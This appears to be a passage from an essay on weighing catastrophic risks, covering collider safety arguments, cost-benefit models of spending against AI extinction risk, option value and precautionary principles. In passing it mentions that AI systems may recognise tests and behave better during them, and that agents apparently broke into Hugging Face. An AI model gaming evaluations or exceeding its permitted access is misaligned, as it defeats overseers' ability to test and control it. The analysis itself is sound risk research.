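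Brookhaven's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued from theory that collisions like RHIC's are a poor way to make strangelets, and that any small enough to be made there shouldn't be stable enough to be dangerous. But physicists also wanted evidence that didn't depend on theory. The usual evidence is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them.

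Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray strikes the Moon, any strangelet it produces moves at nearly the speed of light and would probably break apart. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so they could produce a strangelet almost at rest, which would be more likely to survive.

They therefore looked at the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space:

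1. A slow strangelet made this way would drift with the surrounding gas, which may later form a star.
2. It would consume the star, and the star would blow up much like a supernova.
3. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had increased the number of supernovae by half.
4. So the chance of making a dangerous strangelet in one collision must be below about 10⁻¹⁹.
5. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk is at most about one in 500 million a year.

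Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. At a risk of one in 500 million a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

He also multiplied the bound by the number of people alive. Over the collider's planned ten years, a one-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people comes to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

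Multiplying isn't absurd, since it is the usual way to calculate an expected loss. But De Rújula could fairly have objected to treating the 120 as an estimate, because the supernovae give only an upper limit on the risk. Kent himself says that everything in the analysis is consistent with a risk of zero. Kent objected that physicists had presented the limit as reassuring enough by itself. Brookhaven's reviewers had done the same with a much weaker limit, about one in 10,000, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they withdrew the remark and relied on their theoretical reasons. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* does not challenge those reasons.

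### Why the Earth's survival is weak evidence

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), published five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom identified a different problem with arguments from survival. Even if such disasters quickly destroyed most planets, everyone able to ask about the risk would live on one that had survived. Our survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

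The problem has little effect on the supernova argument, because we can see distant stars whether or not they explode. It matters most for vacuum decay, another feared disaster, in which empty space collapses into a different state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe it elsewhere.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to avoid this problem. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their part of space was destroyed. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They argued that natural collisions are at least a thousand times as frequent as those in accelerators, so the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion a year.

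This correction also contained an error. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent showed that the Earth's late formation is no evidence about disasters that can only strike a planet once it exists, such as a strangelet consuming it, because a planet that forms late is as likely as one that forms early to survive its first few billion years. The reasoning works only if the disaster can also prevent planets from forming, as vacuum decay would. Kent added that, on the most cautious assumptions, natural collisions might outweigh the accelerator's by a factor of only ten. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the Earth's age only for vacuum decay, and they thank Kent for spotting loopholes.

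### Layers of argument for the Large Hadron Collider

When CERN was preparing the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main fear was that it would create tiny black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered it with three arguments, each of which supposes that the ones before it have failed:

1. **The black holes would vanish.** Stephen Hawking's theory implies that they would evaporate almost at once. More generally, quantum physics implies that a heavy object made from ordinary particles will decay back into them unless some law forbids it, and no known law does.
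2. **Lasting ones would be charged.** Cosmic rays would make them too, and charged ones would stop inside the Earth and the Sun, which are still here. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, but the two processes depend on similar physics.
3. **Lasting, uncharged ones would have destroyed stars.** Such a black hole might grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was in danger. If it could grow faster, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, and astronomers can see such stars that are a billion years old or more.

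The third argument's two cases overlap, so there is no gap between them. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave normally. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, growth inside the Earth is too slow to matter. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, the existence of the old stars rules out the black holes. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They found "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

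Ord and colleagues praise the layers but say that these can't prove the risk acceptable without a further argument. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk must be below about one in 6.5 million. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster *given a flaw* must be below 0.15%. They think assuming such a low figure without a good reason would be overly bold.

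There is a fairly good reason, though. A flaw in the safety argument wouldn't create a danger. The collider would still have to be able to make black holes, and they would have to last, lose their charge, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. If each of these had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all five would be about 0.03%. That is only an illustration, and one serious error in our physics could make several of them true at once. But it shows that 0.15% isn't a reckless estimate. Physicists have also looked for tiny black holes in the collider's results since it started up, and found none.

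The layers aren't fully independent either. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail one time in a million. If the first layer's failure raised the second's chance of failing to 50%, all three would fail one time in 20,000.

### Correcting very high estimates

Ord and colleagues developed the correction for tiny risks, but they point out that it works the same way on very large ones. Suppose someone has an argument that superintelligence is 95% likely to destroy us. On reflection, she thinks the argument is 60% likely to be sound and would put the risk at 5% without it (illustrative figures again). Her estimate should be:

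0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.57 + 0.02 = 59%

This is still a terrible risk, but it is well short of near-certainty. To keep her estimate above 90%, she would have to be at least 94% sure of her argument, and few arguments about machines nobody has built deserve that much confidence.

A sceptic must also allow for the chance that his argument is flawed. If he has an argument that the risk is one in a million, thinks it 90% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 5% without it, his overall estimate is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the original figure. He can justify one in a million only by finding much stronger arguments, or separate reasons to think the risk is tiny even if this one fails.

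The correction matters much less for estimates in the middle. If someone accepts Carlsmith's 5%, thinks his argument is 70% likely to be sound, and would estimate 3% if it weren't, she ends up at 4.4%. The probabilities she assigns to the individual steps matter far more. If she already lowered those because the whole story might be wrong, she has made part of the correction, and applying it in full would count the same doubt twice.

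### What the collider physicists had

Nobody has an argument about superintelligence comparable to the ones about colliders. Cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, but nature has never produced a superintelligence whose effects we could observe. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits don't generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible.

Physicists could also replace an unknown number with the worst value that the evidence allowed. For AI, the worst value is hard to identify. An AI system, unlike a particle, may recognise a test and behave better during it. A collider also stays much the same for years, while developers release new AI models every few months, so a safety argument about one model may not apply to the next.

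AI researchers have an advantage over physicists who assess collider risks, because AI systems also fail in small ways that can be counted. There is no record of smaller collider disasters from which to estimate how often a collider would destroy a planet. Ord and colleagues recommend testing an estimate of a huge disaster against what it implies about smaller, more common ones. Someone who claims that AI developers have misbehaviour almost completely under control should therefore also predict how many incidents like the one at Hugging Face we will see next year.

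## Working out the expected cost

An estimate of the risk doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. A government also needs to know how much difference its money would make. The calculation has five steps, which a flood barrier can illustrate (the figures are invented):

1. **The size of the loss.** A flood would do £50 million of damage to a town.
2. **Its probability.** The chance of a flood is 2% a year.
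3. **How much the action lowers that probability.** A barrier would cut the chance to 0.5%. That is a fall of 1.5 percentage points, which saves 0.015 × £50 million = £750,000 a year on average.
4. **What the action costs.** The barrier costs £600,000 a year.
5. **What benefits it forgoes.** The barrier keeps some boats out of the harbour, so the town loses £100,000 a year in trade.

The barrier saves the town £50,000 a year more than it costs, so the town should build it. A second town has a 10% chance of the same flood, but a barrier there would only cut that to 9.5%, which would save £250,000 a year. At the same price, the second town shouldn't build one, even though its risk is five times as high, because the decision depends on how much the barrier reduces the risk. People who argue about whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10% are arguing about the second step, and they may disagree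 even more about the third.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments compare money with deaths by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways of measuring it. Researchers can ask people directly, or they can study people's choices, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death in return for $1,000. On average, one will die as a result, and together they receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

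The $10 million figure isn't a price at which anyone would sell their life, and it is less reliable for bigger risks. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the roughly $86,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. Many people couldn't pay that much.

The same value gives us a break-even test. If a measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 340 of the 340 million Americans on average, which is worth $3.4 billion. A $100 billion programme is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the chance by about three in 100,000. To use this test, we need to know how much the programme would lower the chance of extinction, but not the total risk.

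### Jones's model of what to spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c. After a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If that doesn't happen, the person enjoys the rest of their life, which is worth V. The person wants to make this as large as possible:

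u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that comes from consumption, and β slightly discounts the future. Spending should rise until the last dollar brings exactly as much as it costs:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

This is the model's first-order condition. The left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If we multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c)c, we get

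s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

where s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk. The right side now has three factors:

- **Effectiveness (η).** This is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%.
- **Risk (δ).** Jones uses 1%.
- **Value of life.** Consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it.

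The rough answer is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these baseline values, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in either calculation.

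Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, known as a Monte Carlo simulation. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The average isn't quite a recommendation, because a government has to choose one budget without knowing which inputs are correct, and the best single budget may not equal the average of the budgets it would choose if it knew.

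### What the answer depends on

Only one of the model's main inputs has much data behind it:

| Input | Baseline | Basis | Best share of GDP if the input is lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a life | $10 million | Studies of pay and risk | 8.3% at $5 million, 20.2% at $15 million |
| Risk without any spending | 1% | Expert opinion | 8.3% at 0.5%, 23.2% at 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | Assumed | 5.9% at 20%, 20.8% at 80% |
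| Part of that share removed by a year's GDP | 50% | Assumed | 7.2% at 20%, 12.5% at 80% |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | Assumed | 16.9% at 5 years, 10.2% at 20 years |

In the fourth row, more effective spending lowers the best amount from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a smaller budget is then enough to remove most of the risk that spending can remove.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that Jones takes it for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Anyone who doubts this can use a risk lower than 1%, so the objection concerns the size of an input, not the method.

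Lowering the risk affects the two versions of the calculation very differently. At a risk of 0.01%, a hundredth of Jones's figure, the rough formula gives spending of 0.018% of GDP if the other two factors stay fixed. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so 0.018% is about $5.6 billion a year. In the full model, the best amount to spend is already zero at a risk of 0.1%. The rough formula can never reach zero because it assumes that 1% more spending always cuts the risk by the same percentage, which makes the first few dollars extremely effective. In the full model the first dollars have a limited effect, so they aren't worth spending if the risk is small enough.

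### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The 15.8% is inconsistent with Jones's own figures, in which spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $25,000 to each American (0.25% of $10 million), but a year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. The first dollars spent reduce the risk more than the average dollar, but even they buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety each, so someone who cares only about their own life, as Jones assumes, should spend nothing.

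The model seems to give 15.8% because of a units error. It measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but compares this with a share of income as if the person gave up that share for only one year. They give it up for ten, and the model counts all ten years when calculating how far the risk falls.

If we also include ten years of cost, each of Jones's ten-year results applies to a risk ten times as high. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP when the risk is 10%, 8.3% when it is 5%, and zero when it is 1%. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The same correction reduces the rough formula's 1.8% of GDP to 0.18% a year, and its $5.6 billion to about $560 million.

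Even $560 million is more than anyone seems to be spending. The world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI, according to an estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column. 5% is the median answer AI researchers gave to most versions of the AI Impacts question, although the question wasn't limited to the next ten years. Jones may therefore still be right that we spend too little, but his baseline doesn't show it, mostly because his guess about what money can buy is pessimistic.

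### A cheaper way to buy safety

Shulman and Thornley make a far more hopeful guess. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Their calculation for the United States goes like this:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
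2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit might not come until the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year. That leaves $646 billion.

The package is therefore worth buying. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, and that share alone would justify the expense. Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

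Jones's baseline implies that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost about $12 trillion, some thirty times Shulman and Thornley's figure. Nobody has the data to say which figure is closer for AI. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking us to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one. Their claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds may well be true, but it is a judgement.

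Most of the $400 billion would also go on preventing pandemics. They point out that this part would pay for itself by making another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely, and we can roughly estimate from history how often those happen. Work on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion. By their valuation, that $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This is a small reduction, but there are no past AI catastrophes to help us estimate whether the work would achieve it.

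Economists are starting to account for this ignorance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which builds on Jones's work, models the pace of AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research is. In slides from August 2025, Jones says spending $100 billion is straightforward to justify, but he ends by asking which strategies for reducing the risk are effective. Until someone answers that question, it makes sense to fund a range of projects and expand the ones that work. It would be hard to spend $100 billion a year well straight away.

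### Who would pay

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly, but doubts that it will. She compares AI with asteroids, which also threaten every country at once. She estimates that asteroids have about a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of devastating the United States, and that recent American efforts have halved it. Over ten years that lowers the chance by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,000 American lives on average. The programme cost about $3 billion, or $0.75 million per life saved. Jones's figure for the same purpose is $7.5 million.

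If the country could have bought more protection at the same price, it spent far less than the usual value of a life would justify. Chevalier offers several explanations. People may find tiny probabilities hard to understand, or they may not think of extinction as the sum of eight billion deaths. Countries can also leave the work to others. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends hardly anything. This could be worse with AI, because if one country restricts its developers, a rival might speed up to take advantage.

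None of this shows that the spending would be a mistake. Governments neglected pandemics before 2020, but their neglect didn't make preparation a bad investment. Free-riding doesn't remove the case for acting alone either, since Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives and their package still passed the cost-benefit test. The possibility of a rival speeding up is more serious, and it belongs in the third step of the calculation, because a measure that drives development abroad may barely lower the risk.

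Another objection is that other ways of saving lives are much cheaper. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and saves at least five million lives worldwide on average, or up to $80,000 per life. At their more optimistic 0.5 points, the cost per life is $16,000. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive today, and about nobody else, should therefore give to the health charities first.

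But that comparison covers the whole package, and the best projects in it may be much cheaper than the average. The health charities also couldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still save a life for every $5,000. And unlike a donor, a government spending taxes on its citizens' safety normally considers whether those citizens would think the protection worth the price. For example, it doesn't refuse to repair a dangerous bridge because the same money could save more lives if spent on mosquito nets abroad.

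### What slower AI would give up

Jones's spending model assumes that AI arrives on schedule whatever anyone spends on safety. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI's arrival, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, goes further and says that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI down dramatically, which won't happen because AI is too valuable. Even if his prediction is right, deciding what people should do requires an estimate of the benefits forgone, which is the fifth step.

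An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), calculates the highest risk of extinction worth taking for the benefits of AI. In its main model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The answer depends on γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. It also depends on whether AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

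| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57.2% |
| Quickly (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Very quickly (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, wealth alone justifies little risk, because a third television adds almost nothing to a comfortable life compared with what a person would lose by dying. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

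Longer lives don't lose value in this way. The model discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate. Without economic growth, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of wellbeing at today's death rate and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 66.7 years at half that rate. A gamble on the longer life breaks even when the chance of surviving is 50/66.7, or 75%. Halving the death rate is therefore worth a 25% risk by itself, which accounts for most of the 29.0% and the 26.5%.

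This is a strong objection to stopping AI for ever, if superintelligence really would double life expectancy. It is a much weaker objection to a delay. The model compares using AI now with never using it, and assumes that without AI the death rate never improves. Suppose instead that people could have the same AI ten years later. With Jones's figures for γ = 2, the wait would cost roughly 5% of the value of a good outcome, so it would be worthwhile if safety work in those ten years removed about five percentage points of risk. Jones himself says that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. (The section "Allowing for a loss that cannot be undone" explains why keeping a choice open can be worth something in itself.)

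In his 2025 slides, he also raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. If those could cure cancer without a superintelligence, we would give up much less by waiting to build one. In a simpler version of the 2023 model, consumption grows only if people use AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of that model written for effective altruists, allows for growth without advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for taking large risks.

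### Counting people who aren't born yet

The calculations so far have mostly counted people alive today. In Jones's spending model, adding one future generation the size of today's population raises the optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. When the cost covers all ten years, the same change raises it from zero to about 5%. Under Jones's pessimistic view of how much spending reduces the risk, the case for spending against a 1% risk therefore depends on counting future generations.

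In *The A.I. Dilemma*, giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. Suppose γ is 2 and AI immediately brings infinite consumption. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because a lower death rate would benefit every later generation and allow the population to grow. But the 91.2% again depends on the choice being between AI now and never. Waiting ten years for the same benefits would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about five percentage points.

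Counting everyone who might ever live changes the numbers completely. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives (an illustrative figure), and that each is worth the usual $10 million. Lowering the risk by one in a million would then be worth $10 trillion, about a third of America's GDP. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They think no democratic government could keep such a policy going. (Whether tiny probabilities should have so much influence is the subject of "When a probability is too small to drive the decision".)

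They recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the annual total would be $1.65 billion. The government could spend it on refuges where a small group might survive a catastrophe and rebuild, which would do little for most people alive today.

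Shulman and Thornley also argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future people enormous weight, because the first measures reduce the risk most. In their illustration, a disaster needs two failures, each with a 10% chance, so the risk is 1%. One measure halves the first chance and cuts the risk to 0.5%. A second measure halves the other chance but removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

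That is plausible for pandemics, where many useful measures are fairly cheap. For AI, it depends on whether cheap measures work. If Gans is right that only a dramatic slowdown would help, a government that counted only its present citizens might refuse to pay for a slowdown that one giving great weight to future people would accept. The two policies would leave very different risks.

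## Allowing for a loss that cannot be undone

So far we have weighed possible losses only by their size and probability. An irreversible loss has a further disadvantage, because people who later learn that they chose wrongly can't correct the choice. A town that builds its flood barrier too low can raise it after the first bad winter. But if the town fells an ancient forest to make room for the barrier, and then finds that people valued the forest more, it can't restore the forest.

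### A redwood forest and a road around Paris

Economists worked out the consequences in the 1970s. The best-known paper is Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. As the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Arrow and Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging, without knowing how much people would value it later. If the officials preserve the forest and few people turn out to care, they can still sell the timber, but if they allow logging and people turn out to value the forest, they can't put it back. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefit of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

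Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied whether to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they have no special dislike of risk.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher later wrote that it exists only when people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, they can expect to learn more over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

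### A worked example

Suppose a new technology will bring benefits of 100 if it is harmless. There is a 2% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it brings no benefits and causes a permanent loss of 3,000. (All the figures are illustrative.) Going ahead now is worth

0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 98 − 60 = 38

This is above zero, so going ahead beats never using the technology. But people could also wait, which would reduce the benefits by 10, to 90. If the wait is certain to expose any danger, they will use the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.98 × 90 = 88.2, more than twice as much as going ahead.

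If nobody learns anything during the wait, the expected loss of 60 remains, and waiting is worth 28.2. Each percentage point in the chance of discovering the danger during the wait adds 0.6 to the value of waiting, so waiting is better if that chance is above about 16%. If waiting reduces the benefit by 60 instead of 10, the chance has to be above 98%.

| Chance that the wait exposes the danger | Value of waiting if it costs 10 | Value of waiting if it costs 60 |
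|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.2 | 0 |
| 16% | 38 | 0 |
| 50% | 58.2 | 9.2 |
| 98% | 87 | 38 |
| 100% | 88.2 | 39.2 |

The zeros are cases in which people learn so little, and have lost so much of the benefit, that they should drop the technology.

Whether the loss is permanent matters a lot here, even if its probability and potential size stay the same. Suppose the loss of 3,000 would come as 300 a year for ten years, and people could stop it after the first year by switching the technology off. Going ahead would then be worth 98 − 0.02 × 300 = 92, which is better than waiting, even if the wait were perfectly informative.

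If each wait has a 50% chance of exposing the danger, the example justifies waiting twice, then going ahead if nothing is found. A first wait that finds nothing lowers the probability of danger from 2% to about 1%. A second wait is still worthwhile, because it avoids an expected loss of about 15 and loses about 10 through delay. If it also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and a third wait would avoid an expected loss of only about 8. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the same rule for businesses, which should make an irreversible investment only when delaying it costs more than the information expected from waiting is worth.

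The argument is simplest when the choice is all or nothing, as it is here. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

### What people would learn by waiting

The value of a delay depends on what people learn during it, so anyone who proposes one should explain what they expect to find out, and how. If a company holds back a finished AI model for six months while outsiders test it, the testers can study the system that might be dangerous. If the company instead stops training new models, researchers can study only the older ones, and may learn little about dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

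More time helps people find a danger only if they are looking for it. OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its testers might have learned nothing more from another two months of the same work.

### Why a better technology might deserve slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to technologies such as AI. In its model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster strikes at a random time, and every industry that keeps using it suffers damage each year. Some industries can switch back after the disaster, but others never can.

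Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that one is still to come. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 such years, 3% after 40 and 1% after 60.

An industry should switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

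Here μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of the disaster if it is dangerous (5%), and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back (50%). At the start, their product is 0.5%, so an industry should switch immediately only if the loss from getting stuck would be less than 200 times its gain this year. The least dangerous industries switch first, and the most dangerous wait until decades have passed without a disaster.

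In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the last industries should adopt it after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, they should wait almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies a longer wait for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total.

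This result holds only if the damage is large. If the yearly damage would be smaller than what the industry produces with the new technology, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

The 40 and 60 years also depend on debatable assumptions. One is that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so at first people lose nothing by waiting. If it started out twice as productive and improved by 2.6% a year, then under the same formula about a quarter of industries would switch at once and the last would switch after about 23 years. But at 3.8% a year, the last industries would still wait about 54 years.

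The long wait at 3.8% comes mostly from assuming that the damage keeps growing with the technology forever and that nobody finds a way to repair it. The model discounts future losses by 4% a year, barely more than the growth rate, so half of the damage in the calculation comes more than 340 years after the disaster. Extinction would last that long. But one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples of an irreversible mistake is putting chatbots into secondary schools, and it is hard to believe that schools would still be using a harmful one 340 years later.

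The model also assumes that the technology damages only the industries that adopted it, so gradual adoption limits the harm. A superintelligence used in a single industry might harm everybody, so gradual adoption would give much less protection, although waiting for information could still help.

Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion about regulation depends less on the exact figures. A company that suffers only part of the damage it might cause will adopt the technology too early. If a government can't set a separate tax for each industry, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low enough, and leaving other companies free to choose. They also concede that faster adoption could be best if rules or other safeguards prevented misuse.

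### If only use reveals the danger

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had made a similar assumption about their forest. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. He contrasts "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm before anyone adopts a system, with learning by doing, in which only real use can reveal it.

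Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 30% chance of being harmful, and that it brings a gain of 1 a year if it is harmless and a net loss of 3 a year if it isn't. The expected value of the first year is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a government that expected to learn nothing from using the system should refuse it. But if a year of use would reveal any harm, and the government could then withdraw the system, the expected value of the second year would be 0.7. The two years together come to 0.5, so the government should adopt the system to find out whether it is harmful, which it couldn't do by waiting.

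If the government couldn't withdraw the system, the second year would be worth another −0.2, so the government shouldn't adopt it. Even then, a limited trial can be worthwhile if the risk is a little lower. At a 26% chance of harm, the best plan in Gans's model is to use the system in nearly half the economy for the first year, then everywhere if no harm appears.

Gans was thinking mainly of harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which leave people able to respond. Nobody could learn from a trial that killed everyone. His argument is therefore a good reason to try out weaker systems where failures are small. Investigators learned a lot from the July break-in because the agents were running and left messages that people could read. If a system might do permanent harm the first time it fails, people can learn usefully only by testing it beforehand, but nobody knows which system will be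 the first of that kind.

He also recommends funding research into several AI designs, which would keep alternatives open without delaying anything. Otherwise, by the time a harm appears, developers may have gone so far with one design that switching to a safer one is very difficult.

### Precautionary principles

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a danger before anyone has proved it is real. A famous example is in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one bad excuse for doing nothing, but gives no guidance on how much to spend.

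Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is. He argues that regulators should then accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing the harm later. How much they should accept depends on what the option is worth. For AI, the loss could be a slower release, or the expense of making sure that people can shut a system down.

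Sunstein warns that irreversibility justifies special precautions only when the loss is also large. An afternoon spent playing tennis is gone for good, and losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but neither loss is large enough to call for them.

He describes the attitude of people who worry about irreversible harm as "act, then learn". That makes sense for climate change, because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, and waiting lets them build up. The underlying principle is to prefer the choice that people can still change later. With a dangerous AI system, that principle favours holding back, because releasing the system may be impossible to undo.

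The blog post *Taking AI risks seriously* proposes a much stronger rule, under which those who warn of a catastrophe only have to show that it is plausible, while those who disagree have to *prove* that AI is safe. No technology could pass this test. In the worked example, the rule would forbid going ahead even if the chance of danger were one in a million instead of 2%, which would make going ahead worth 99.997 out of a possible 100. The rule would also forbid a ban on AI, since nobody can prove that we won't need AI to stop a pandemic.

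The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in his 2006 article *A Core Precautionary Principle*, looked for the cases in which it makes sense to plan for the worst. The rule he considered is called maximin: compare the worst outcome of each choice, and pick the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who always followed it would never cross a road. Gardiner adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls to limit when the rule applies:

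1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees.
3. The other choices could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept.
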